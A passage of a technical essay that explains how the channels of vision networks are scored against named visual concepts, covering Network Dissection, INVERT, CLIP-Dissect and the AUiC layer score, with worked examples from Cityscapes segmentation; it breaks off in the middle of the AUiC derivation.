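# Measuring whether the channels of a vision network match named visual concepts, and what such alignment costs in segmentation accuracy

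## Channels, concepts and semantic segmentation

A deep vision network passes an image through a long series of layers to produce an answer, such as the name of an object or a label for every pixel. Each layer computes a set of numerical features, or channels, from the output of the layer before it. Training usually corrects only the final answer, so a channel in the middle of the network need not represent anything a person could name. Some channels do, and *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows examples from earlier networks, such as one channel that is active on table lamps and another that is active on bicycle wheels. Many other channels match no obvious word.

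People who want to check a vision network before trusting it, for instance in a driving system, have a practical reason to find out what its channels represent. Researchers have therefore tried to score how well channels match named visual concepts, and some have rebuilt networks to improve the match. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) did both in *Semantic Bottlenecks*. They proposed a score for a whole layer, the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC), and inserted narrow layers of concept channels, called semantic bottlenecks, into networks that label street scenes. Their work raises the question of whether a network loses accuracy when it has to work through channels that people can name.

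### Channels and activation maps

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. An image enters as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, each of them a block of weights that covers, say, 3×3 locations on all the incoming grids at once. At every location the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and in most networks replaces a negative result with zero. For filter $k$ at location $(i,j)$ this gives

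$$A_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c,u,v} w_{k,c,u,v}\; x_c(i+u,\, j+v)\Big),$$

where $x_c$ is the incoming grid number $c$, and $u$ and $v$ run over the positions inside the filter. The feature that filter $k$ computes is a channel, and the grid of values $A_k$ that it takes over one image is the channel's activation map. The next layer receives all these maps as its own incoming grids. Papers also call a channel a unit, a filter or a neuron.

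Because the weights are the same everywhere, when a wheel moves to the right in the image, the response to it also moves to the right in the map. It therefore makes sense to lay an activation map over the image and look at what lies under the bright regions. The maps are usually coarser than the image, and a network produces many of them. PSPNet, one of the two segmentation networks that Losch and colleagues modified, has 512, 1,024 and 4,096 channels at the three depths where they tried their bottlenecks.

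The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector of 768, 1,024 or 1,280 numbers, depending on the size of the model. The layers then update these vectors. The $k$-th number from every patch's vector, laid out in the order of the patches, can serve as an activation map. With patches of 16×16 pixels, an image of 512×512 pixels yields a map of 32×32 values.

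The analogy is imperfect. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain, a convolutional network has locality and the two-dimensional neighbourhood built into every layer, while the self-attention layers of a transformer let every patch draw on every other patch. A high value at one patch may therefore depend partly on a distant part of the scene. This can also happen in a deep convolutional network, but there the influence has to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

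### Concepts spread over many channels

In this field, a concept is a visual category with a name and annotations, such as an object, part, material, texture or colour. A channel is aligned with a concept to the degree that it is active where the concept is present and inactive elsewhere. Ideally, each channel matches exactly one concept. Trained networks usually have distributed representations, in which a pattern across many channels carries the evidence for a concept and each channel takes part in many patterns.

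One reason for this is that the same information can sit on different axes. Suppose a layer has a channel $w$ that is active on wheels and a channel $v$ that is active on foliage. Replace them with

$$a = \frac{w+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{w-v}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Now $a$ is high on both wheels and foliage, and neither new channel has a sensible name. The layer has lost no information, because $w = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, and the next layer can include this conversion in its own weights. Bau and colleagues make the general point that if a layer's output is rotated by any orthogonal matrix $Q$, and the rest of the network starts by multiplying by $Q^T$, the network's answers stay exactly the same. We therefore cannot tell from a network's accuracy whether its channels are nameable.

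The other reason is that a layer with $d$ channels cannot give each of $n$ features its own channel if $n$ is larger than $d$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons. Purple is at the point (1, 1), as a mixture of red and blue, and at least one neuron has to represent more than one colour. Such sharing is workable when features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them occur in any one input, because two features that share a channel are then seldom active together. This arrangement is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in small networks trained on synthetic data, for example by representing five features in two dimensions and varying how sparse the features were.

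Those experiments establish that training can produce superposition, but not how much of it a segmentation network contains. A network that segments street scenes may have relatively little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing directions, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. If this also holds for segmentation networks, "road" should be easier to find in a single channel than "bicycle chain".

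Both causes make activation maps hard to interpret in the same way. A single map is bright on several unrelated things, and no single map shows whether the network has detected a given concept. To check for that concept, a person has to find the right weighted combination among hundreds or thousands of maps.

### Semantic segmentation and its score

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image one label from a fixed list, such as road, car or pole. It does not separate one car from another. The task suits the study of channels because the network's output and its channel activations are both spatial maps. The network must preserve spatial information to label each pixel, so the activations of a wheel channel in a middle layer can be compared with the wheel's actual location.

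The usual measure of success is intersection over union, or IoU. For one class, count the pixels that the network labels correctly (true positives, TP), the pixels that it wrongly gives this label (false positives, FP) and the pixels of the class that it misses (false negatives, FN). Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

The numerator is the overlap of the predicted region and the annotated region, and the denominator is the area they cover together. Segmentation mIoU is the plain average of this figure over all classes. Take an image of 100 pixels in which the network calls four road pixels "car", two car pixels "road" and two pole pixels "road":

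| Class | Annotated pixels | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 70 | 66 | 4 | 4 | 66/74 = 0.89 |
| Car | 26 | 24 | 4 | 2 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| Pole | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The network labels 92 of the 100 pixels correctly, but its mIoU is only 0.73 (reported in papers as 73). Missing two pixels halves the pole's IoU, and the pole counts as much as the road in the average.

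Real benchmarks sum the pixel counts over all images before dividing, so large nearby objects dominate the score for their class. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, warn about this bias, which matters in street scenes because a car may fill a third of the picture or a few dozen pixels. They also measured how much coarse maps lower the score by shrinking the correct annotations, enlarging them again and scoring the result as if it were a prediction. Shrinking by a factor of 8 brought the mIoU to 90.7, a factor of 16 to 84.6 and a factor of 32 to 75.4, with no mistake about the content of the scene. The loss comes from edges and thin objects, where Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, also locate most of the errors of current networks.

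Pixel accuracy and mIoU can move in opposite directions. In an early version of their work, *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) trained an ordinary PSPNet for 10,000 further steps without any bottleneck. Its pixel accuracy rose from 95.2 to 95.6 per cent while its mIoU fell from 78.5 to 76.2. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards correct pixels, most of which belong to large classes. So if a network loses about two points of mIoU after being altered and retrained, the alteration need not be the cause.

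### Broden and Cityscapes

Scoring a channel against a concept requires images marked with the concept's location. Bau and colleagues built such a dataset for Network Dissection, their method for scoring single channels, and named it Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". Broden has six kinds of labels and merges five existing datasets: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset.

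| Kind of concept | Where the labels come from | Number of classes | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Computed automatically | 11 | 59,250 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | Describable Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Part | Pascal-Part and ADE | 234 | 854 |
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Object | Pascal-Context and ADE | 584 | 491 |

The class counts add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 1,197. The totals most likely differ because some words, such as "door", name both an object and a part. Losch and colleagues leave out the 468 scenes and work with 729 concepts, which equals 1,197 minus 468.

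Most Broden labels are assigned pixel by pixel, but a scene or texture label covers the entire image. One pixel can carry several labels at once. Bau and colleagues give the example of a black pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg". In Broden it is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black", because the merging of labels discards positions such as "left" and "front". A channel that is active there could match any of the three labels, and only its activity on other images can show which one fits. A channel that responds to something recognisable but absent from Broden gets a low score, so a low score does not prove that a channel is meaningless.

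Cityscapes supplies the segmentation task. Cordts and colleagues recorded street scenes from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly German, over spring, summer and autumn and in fair weather. They annotated 5,000 images in fine detail, at more than an hour and a half per image, and divided them into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, with each city wholly inside one of these sets. The labels of the test images are not public, which is why so many papers, Losch and colleagues' included, report results on the 500 validation images. Of the 30 annotated classes the benchmark scores 19:

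- road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain and sky;
- person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle.

Each pixel here has only one label, and conventions settle the difficult cases. Someone standing beside a bicycle is labelled as a person, someone on it as a rider, and a driver visible through the windscreen of a closed car as part of the car. Two annotators who labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96 per cent of the pixels.

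*Semantic Prism* (2026) still uses Cityscapes as its primary test, with the same training and validation images. The best network that Cordts and colleagues tested in 2016 reached an mIoU of 67.1 on the test set. On the validation set, Losch and colleagues' own training runs gave 77.6 for PSPNet and 79.6 for MS-OCRNet before they added any bottleneck. *Reload-Mamba* (2026) reports 83.2, with the caution that Cityscapes results depend heavily on image crops, training data and test procedure. Small differences between papers therefore mean little, and it is more informative to compare a network with an altered version trained in the same way.

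*DINOv3* (2025), a large vision transformer trained without labels, reaches 81.1 with its weights frozen and a single linear layer trained to predict each patch's class from the patch's vector. The vector must therefore contain information about classes such as "car" and "pole" in a simple form. But the linear layer takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the vector, so this result is possible even if no single number matches a class.

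### Three goals that may conflict

Losch and colleagues want a layer with as few channels as possible, each tied to one semantic concept, in a network that loses as little accuracy as possible. They concede that having few channels is not strictly necessary for making a representation less distributed, but it gives a human observer less to examine.

Matching channels to concepts could lower segmentation accuracy. If a network gains capacity by letting many features share its channels, then allowing only one concept per channel removes that capacity, and cutting 4,096 channels to a few dozen reduces capacity further. A fixed list of concepts may also omit something that the task needs. In 2019, Losch and colleagues described inspectability and end-to-end training, in which only the final answer guides the network, as "competing goals". They still expected to reconcile the two, because earlier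 studies had found channels that partly match objects, textures and colours in networks that had not been trained to have them.

The goals are also easy to satisfy trivially. The output layer of any Cityscapes network has 19 named channels, with no loss of accuracy. Losch and colleagues observed that a bottleneck whose concepts were the output classes would merely move the segmentation task to an earlier layer. For their supervised bottleneck they therefore chose parts and materials, such as wheel, windshield, foliage and metal, that a network might use to recognize a car or a tree. How much the goals conflict thus depends on which concepts the channels must match and how early in the network they must match them.

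Even a layer that met all the goals would leave the decision itself unexplained. A wheel channel may match every wheel in the dataset while the later layers don't use it, or use it in a way nobody would guess from its name. Losch and colleagues accordingly describe inspectability as "a way towards" interpretability. Marcos and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, object that in semantic bottlenecks the decoder between the concept channels and the output is highly non-linear and therefore difficult to study. Replacing the decoder with a single linear layer would make each concept's contribution easy to read, but that contribution would no longer depend on which other concepts were present, so a wheel would count equally towards "bicycle" whether there was a saddle or a windscreen above it.

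## Scoring one channel against one concept

Network Dissection treats each channel as a rough segmentation of some concept. It marks where the channel is most active and measures how well those regions overlap the pixels labeled with that concept. Bau and colleagues apply it to trained networks without training them further, by running the Broden images through each network and recording the activations.

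### The procedure

1. For every image $x$, record the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each channel $k$.
2. Pool all the values that channel $k$ takes, over all images and locations, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. Call the result $S_k(x)$.
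4. Mark every pixel where $S_k(x) \geq T_k$. These pixels form the binary mask $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare the mask with the annotation $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, summing over the images before dividing:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

6. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU, and count the channel as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.
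7. Count the distinct concepts among the detectors of a layer. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors. Five channels that all detect dogs add one to it.

The sums in step 5 cover only images that have at least one label of the same kind as $c$. Without this rule, a photograph from the texture dataset, which has no object labels, would count as an image without cars.

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images of 100×100 pixels, or 10 million pixels in all, with every kind of label on every image. The mask of any channel then covers about 50,000 pixels. One channel might score as follows:

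| Concept | Annotated pixels | Overlap with mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 80,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 | 0.18 |
| Car | 600,000 | 45,000 | 605,000 | 0.07 |
| Black | 1,500,000 | 40,000 | 1,510,000 | 0.03 |

The channel is labelled a wheel detector even though 90 per cent of its mask lies on cars and only 40 per cent on wheels. "Car" scores lower because the mask misses most of the car pixels.

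### What the detector counts showed

Bau and colleagues began with AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, which they examined after training on ImageNet (photographs of 1,000 kinds of object) and on Places (scenes such as kitchens and coasts). Colours and textures dominated the labels in the early layers, and objects and parts became common in the last. Zhou and colleagues give counts for the Places version, based on descriptions that people wrote and other people confirmed:

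| Layer | Channels | With a confirmed description | Colour | Texture | Object | Material, part or scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 6 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 30 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 40 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 45 |

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports the same progression in a newer network, ResNet50. A more extensively trained version had more channels for whole animals and fewer for animal parts.

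The last convolutional layer of ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues connect this ranking with depth, but the layers also differ in width, with 2,048 channels in ResNet-152 and 256 in AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of channels, VGG came first.

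Widening a layer can alone raise the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels and simplified the layers after it. The new network had many more unique detectors, and its accuracy on Places365 was about half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new concepts.

The training task also affected which detectors emerged. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects in it. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles or predicting sounds, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network that learned to colourise grey images had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. When Zhou and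 colleagues trained a ResNet18 to write captions, many object detectors emerged.

To study training conditions, Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet on Places205 with one change at a time:

- Three runs from different random starting weights reached about 50.0 per cent accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors.
- Without dropout, which switches off random channels during training, accuracy was 49.2 per cent. There were more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.
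- With batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, accuracy rose to 50.5 per cent but the number of detectors fell considerably.

Network Dissection suggests that batch normalisation reduces the number of detectors by making it easy for training to rotate a layer's axes. A random rotation removed 80 per cent of AlexNet's unique detectors without changing its output, but the paper offers this explanation as an intuition and does not test it. Batch normalisation lowered the detector count and widening raised it, while accuracy barely changed, so neither detector count nor accuracy determines the other.

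Object and part detectors appeared after about 10,000 training steps. Bau and colleagues found no general shift from textures to objects within the last layer, although Zhou and colleagues saw individual channels change concept, including two that detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes. Channels also changed concept when an AlexNet trained on ImageNet was retrained on Places. In its last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 channels kept their concept. Of the other 117, 47 moved to something of similar shape, 31 to a similar texture and 18 to a similar colour. One channel that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

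Bau and colleagues also tested whether networks with more detectors are more useful for other tasks by training a linear classifier on each network's last convolutional layer to recognise 40 human actions. Accuracy rose with the number of unique object detectors, and Zhou and colleagues found the same on three datasets of scenes and objects. But the networks form two clusters. Those trained on human labels have more object detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without labels, so the correlation may mostly reflect the kind of training. The most accurate network on the action task, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, had fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on Places365.

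### What the thresholds do to the scores

An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. If a mask and a concept each cover 50,000 pixels, they reach it by sharing about 3,850, so more than 92 per cent of the mask can lie outside the concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that Bau and colleagues don't explain why they chose this threshold, and that even the best examples they show reach only about 0.30. He adds that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any channel of ResNet, while "airplane" matches up to 37 channels.

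The 0.04 cut-off is still above chance for a single comparison, because a mask that covers a random 0.5 per cent of the pixels has an expected IoU below 0.005 with any concept. Picking the best of 1,197 concepts raises the score that luck can produce, especially for concepts with few images, and Network Dissection has no significance test for this. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by noting that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That supports using 0.04 to compare networks, but it is a weak basis for naming a single channel.

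The fixed 0.5 per cent has a less obvious effect. If a mask covers a share $q$ of all pixels and a concept covers a share $p$, then

$$\text{IoU} \leq \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}.$$

With $q = 0.005$, a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent or less than 0.02 per cent of the pixels can never score above 0.04. These limits are approximate, because enlarging the maps and leaving out images without relevant labels change $q$ a little. In a dataset of street scenes, "road" could easily exceed the upper limit, and then even a channel that was active on every road pixel and nowhere else would not count as a road detector.

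Small concepts have a further disadvantage when they are part of a larger one. Suppose that, in the dataset of 10 million pixels, headlights cover 2,000 pixels and cars cover 100,000, and that a channel is most active on headlights and next most active on the rest of the car. The mask contains 50,000 pixels, so it includes all the headlights and 48,000 pixels from the rest of the car. The IoU is 2,000/50,000 = 0.04 for "headlight" and 50,000/100,000 = 0.50 for "car". The channel is therefore labeled "car", even though it is most active on headlights. Coarse activation maps make this worse, since a single value may cover an area much larger than a headlight.

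A top fraction of 0.5 per cent is easiest to justify for a bell-shaped distribution, where it selects values more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, but many channels have other distributions. For example, a channel may be uniformly high on foliage, which covers 3 per cent of the pixels, and near zero elsewhere. The threshold then falls within the high values, so the mask contains only a sixth of the foliage and the IoU cannot exceed 0.17, even though the channel separates foliage perfectly. In a layer that replaces negative values with zero, another channel may be positive at only 0.1 per cent of locations. Its threshold is then zero, and step 4, applied literally, marks every pixel. A channel with no clear response to anything still gets a mask of the usual size.

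Zhou and colleagues varied the fraction from 0.25 to 4 per cent. They found fewer objects at stricter thresholds, while at looser ones more channels received general labels such as colours and textures. At 0.5 per cent, one channel detected paintings and another detected horses, but at looser thresholds "brown" was the best match for both. The bound on IoU helps to explain this, because a larger mask can overlap better with a larger concept. A channel's label therefore depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

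### INVERT: ranking images by activation

Pixel labels are expensive, which limits the vocabulary. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, propose a method called INVERT that only needs to know which images contain a concept. It usually reduces each activation map to its average $f_k(x)$ and then measures how often an image with the concept has a higher value than an image without it. If $P$ is the set of images with concept $c$ and $N$ the set without it,

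$$\text{AUC}_{k,c} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{y \in P}\, \sum_{x \in N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_k(x) < f_k(y)\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of classifiers that has no connection with AUiC. If two images with wheels have averages of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without wheels have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the order is right in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5. No activation threshold is necessary, which removes the problems of the fixed 0.5 per cent.

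INVERT can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For one channel of a ResNet18, the best combination of three concepts was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 but applied to only 0.3 per cent of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a label to apply to at least 1 per cent, the resulting label described public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82. Without such a minimum, the labels with the highest AUC thus tend to be narrow.

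A high AUC can be misleading for a rare concept. Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet images, 50 from each class. With an AUC of 0.95, an average image of the class has about 2,500 images from other classes ranked above it, so the class may be missing from the channel's strongest responses. Estimates for rare concepts are also less reliable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) reports simulations in which a concept present in one image in a thousand gave much larger errors for AUC than for IoU.

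Unlike Network Dissection, INVERT has a significance test, because the AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic for comparing two groups. For one channel of a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, and the labels found by INVERT had p-values below 0.005. However, a p-value for a single channel and label does not correct for searching over many labels. About seven of the 1,473 available ImageNet classes and broader categories would have p-values below 0.005 by chance, even for a channel unrelated to all of them.

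INVERT still depends on a fixed list of concepts, so a channel that responds to something outside the list can get a confident wrong name as well as a low score. Bykov and colleagues found that it labeled one ResNet18 channel "African chameleon". When they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text" with an AUC of 0.99. The wrong name had hidden a flaw in the network, which used Chinese watermarks as evidence for the class "carton".

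### CLIP-Dissect: words from a vision-language model

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, do without concept labels altogether. They use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which turns images and texts into vectors and places matching ones close together. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity between every probing image and every word in a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words.
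2. Record the average of each channel's activation map on every image.
3. Give the channel the word that best fits the images on which it is most active.

For the last step, let $p(t \mid x_i)$ be the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x_i$. The score of the word for channel $k$ is

$$s_k(t) = \sum_i \log\!\big(1 + r_{k,i}\,(p(t \mid x_i) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t).$$

The weight $r_{k,i}$ falls from 0.998 for the channel's most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. A word loses about 6.2 points if it does not fit the top image at all, and 3.5 if it does not fit the hundredth. The final term lowers the score of words that fit many channels of the layer, by an amount that $\lambda$ controls. The label therefore depends on at most 100 images, and what the channel does at moderate or low activation does not affect it.

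CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. CLIP-Dissect can also supply words for things that no probing image contains. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs without dogs or birds, Oikarinen and Weng found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog outputs and the right species for 22 of 59 bird outputs. They identified a heron output from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. In such cases, the word depends on which images CLIP rates as similar to a heron. Bykov and colleagues object that such methods use one opaque model to explain another.

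CLIP-Dissect and INVERT both beat Network Dissection at naming the output channels of classifiers, whose correct names are known. CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58 per cent of the scene classes that Broden covers, while Network Dissection named 44 per cent. INVERT correctly named 73 per cent of a ResNet18's ImageNet classes, while Network Dissection named 19 per cent. But each output channel of a classifier gives a single number per image, so Network Dissection has no map to compare with the labels. Bykov and colleagues also tested two networks whose outputs they could treat as maps. INVERT scored 98.8 per cent on the first and Network Dissection 95.1 per cent, and both scored 95.2 per cent on the second. The large differences on classifiers are therefore weak evidence of how the methods compare on convolutional channels in the middle of a network.

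### What is lost without location

Reducing a map to one number makes it hard to tell apart concepts that occur together. If wheels, cars and asphalt nearly always appear together, a channel that is active on asphalt may get as high an AUC for "wheel" as a real wheel channel. IoU would separate the two. Street scenes are especially difficult because AUC requires images without the concept, and nearly every street image contains road. Averaging also dilutes a strong response to a small object, so a weak response to the whole background can have a higher average.

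Oikarinen and Weng say the main limitation of their method, CLIP-Dissect, is that it ignores location. This makes low-level concepts harder to detect, and the labels are sometimes more abstract than the images warrant. Yan and colleagues also got words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic" from CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50, where Network Dissection gave concrete ones. Network Dissection's labels also changed less when they resampled the probing images, and they suggest that its use of location may be the reason. Although overlap depends on thresholds, it remains the more relevant measure for segmentation, where the network has to place each concept correctly.

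### Channels that encode an absence

All three methods compare activations with labels or words. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that name single channels do not test whether the named concept is responsible for a prediction. These methods can also miss concepts that make a channel less active. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence, which means that adding the concept to an image lowers the channel's activation.

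A network can build a channel that a concept suppresses by combining a negative weight on a channel that detects the concept with a positive contribution from something else. For example, a channel might receive $+1$ times the activation for "person" and $-1$ times the activation for "bicycle". Its activation would be high for pedestrians and low for cyclists, which could help a segmentation network separate persons from riders. Network Dissection might label it a person channel. "Bicycle" would have an IoU near zero, the same as a concept that has no effect on the channel, such as "sofa". In layers that replace negative values with zero, the difference between suppression and no effect is not visible in the activation map either.

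Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in three ImageNet classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images with the highest activation and pasted a patch of 48×48 pixels into a random corner. The patch was either random, or one on which the channel was most active, or one on which it was least active. The average activations were:

| Inserted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
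|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches removed about two thirds of the activation in VGG19 and more than four fifths in ResNet-50, while random patches removed about a tenth. Damage to the image therefore cannot explain most of the drop. In several channels, the suppressing patches came from closely related classes. For example, one channel that was active on border collies became less active in response to parts of a Leonberger, another dog breed. The experiment is stronger evidence for suppression than for nameable concepts, since nobody had to name the patches.

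Mu and Andreas (2020) had earlier extended Network Dissection to produce labels containing NOT, but these labels record that a channel's mask does not overlap a concept in the probing images, not that the channel encodes the concept's absence. When Hesse and colleagues inserted patches of the negated concepts, the activation of these channels in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches. In ResNet-50 there was no difference. Finding an encoded absence requires changing the image or looking at the lowest activations, measured before negative values are set to zero.

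### Dissecting vision transformers

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label channels in four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. Each had 12 blocks, with 768 labelled channels per block. Colours dominated the first block and had almost vanished by the last, where objects, animals and plants were common. This progression resembled that of convolutional networks, even though self-attention is not local. The number of different concepts rose from fewer than 100 in early blocks to about twice as many in late ones. The early number was low because many channels shared the same concept. In the first block of the transformer trained with labels, for example, 19 channels received the word "green".

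Training also affected which concepts the channels matched. About a quarter of the labelled channels in the late blocks of CLIP's own image network stood for activities such as golf or cooking, which often appear in captions. Retraining on bird species or blood cells generally reduced the number of concepts and shifted them towards the new task.

These results are better evidence of the kinds of concepts in a layer than of how well its channels match them. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the labels that scored above their layer's average, so a layer with poor labels throughout could keep as many channels as a layer with good ones. In each of the four transformers, the rule kept an average of between 309 and 331 channels per block, about two fifths of the total. It kept about the same share in the three deepest layers of a ResNet50.

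CLIP-Dissect also discards location, because it averages over the patches. Bykov and colleagues' transformer examples use the class token, an extra vector that summarises the image and belongs to no patch, so overlap with an annotation is undefined for them. Some channels take both positive and negative values, and a search for the highest activations misses any information that strongly negative values may carry.

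Single channels may also be the wrong unit to examine in these networks. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), human raters found the features of a sparse autoencoder easier to interpret than the original channels in every layer. *DISCOVER* (2023) instead changes the transformer so that its channels compete in blocks and only the winner of each block stays active. With 16 channels per block, 6.25 per cent of a layer is active at any time, leaving far fewer channels to examine for a given image. The altered networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary ones and sometimes exceeded it.

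## A single score for a whole layer

Labels for single channels do not settle whether one layer is easier to inspect than another. Network Dissection compares layers by counting unique detectors, but the count depends on two fixed thresholds and tends to grow with the width of the layer. Losch and colleagues wanted a number that would let them compare an ordinary layer of 4,096 channels with a bottleneck of a few dozen. They set three requirements:

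- The score runs from 0, when no channel matches a concept, to 1, when every channel overlaps one perfectly.
- It works for any network, whatever activation function the layer uses.
- It does not depend on how much of the image a concept covers.

Like Network Dissection, the AUiC score uses activation maps and pixel labels. It differs in its overlap measure, its choice of threshold and the way it combines the channels.

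### Balanced IoU and the fitted threshold

Let $M_k(x)$ be the pixels of image $x$ where channel $k$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and $L_c(x)$ the pixels labelled with concept $c$. A bar marks the remaining pixels. The balanced IoU of the channel and the concept is

$$b_{k,c}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_x |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum_x |M_k \cup L_c|} + \frac{\sum_x |\overline{M_k} \cap \overline{L_c}|}{\sum_x |\overline{M_k} \cup \overline{L_c}|}\right).$$

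The first fraction is plain IoU, and the second is IoU for the background. Losch and colleagues call the result mIoU, but the segmentation score has the same name, so "balanced IoU" is less confusing. The sums include images without the concept, so a wheel channel scores lower if it is active in images without wheels.

Instead of fixing the threshold in advance, Losch and colleagues search for the best one for every pair of channel and concept. They then give each channel the concept with the highest result:

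$$\theta^*_{k,c} = \arg\max_\theta\, b_{k,c}(\theta), \qquad c^*_k = \arg\max_c\, b_{k,c}(\theta^*_{k,c}).$$

For 4,096 channels and the 729 Broden concepts, this takes about three million searches.

Fitting the threshold removes several problems of the fixed 0.5 per cent threshold. A channel that is uniformly high on foliage and near zero elsewhere can now have a mask that covers all the foliage, not just a sixth of it. AUiC also meets the second requirement, because the score depends only on the order of a channel's activations. Applying any function that preserves this order leaves the set of possible masks, and therefore the score, unchanged apart from small effects of enlarging the maps.

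A fitted threshold would not work with plain IoU. If road covers 35 per cent of the pixels, a threshold low enough to mark every pixel gives any channel an IoU of 0.35 with "road", so useless channels would all be labelled road detectors. Balanced IoU prevents this because a mask that covers every pixel leaves no background, which makes the second fraction zero.

### From channels to a layer

Write $b_k$ for the balanced IoU of channel $k$ with its best concept. AUiC takes the share of the $K$ channels that reach a cut-off $\xi$ and integrates it over all cut-offs from 0.5 to 1:

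$$\text{AUiC} = \frac{2}{K}\int_{0.5}^{1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[b_k \geq \xi]\, d\xi.$$

The factor 2 makes up for the length of the interval, which is one half. For a channel with $b_k = 0.60$, the indicator is 1 for cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.60 and 0 above that, so the channel adds 0.10 to the integral. A channel below 0.5 adds nothing. The integral therefore reduces to

$$\text{AUiC} = \frac{2}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; b_k - 0.5),$$

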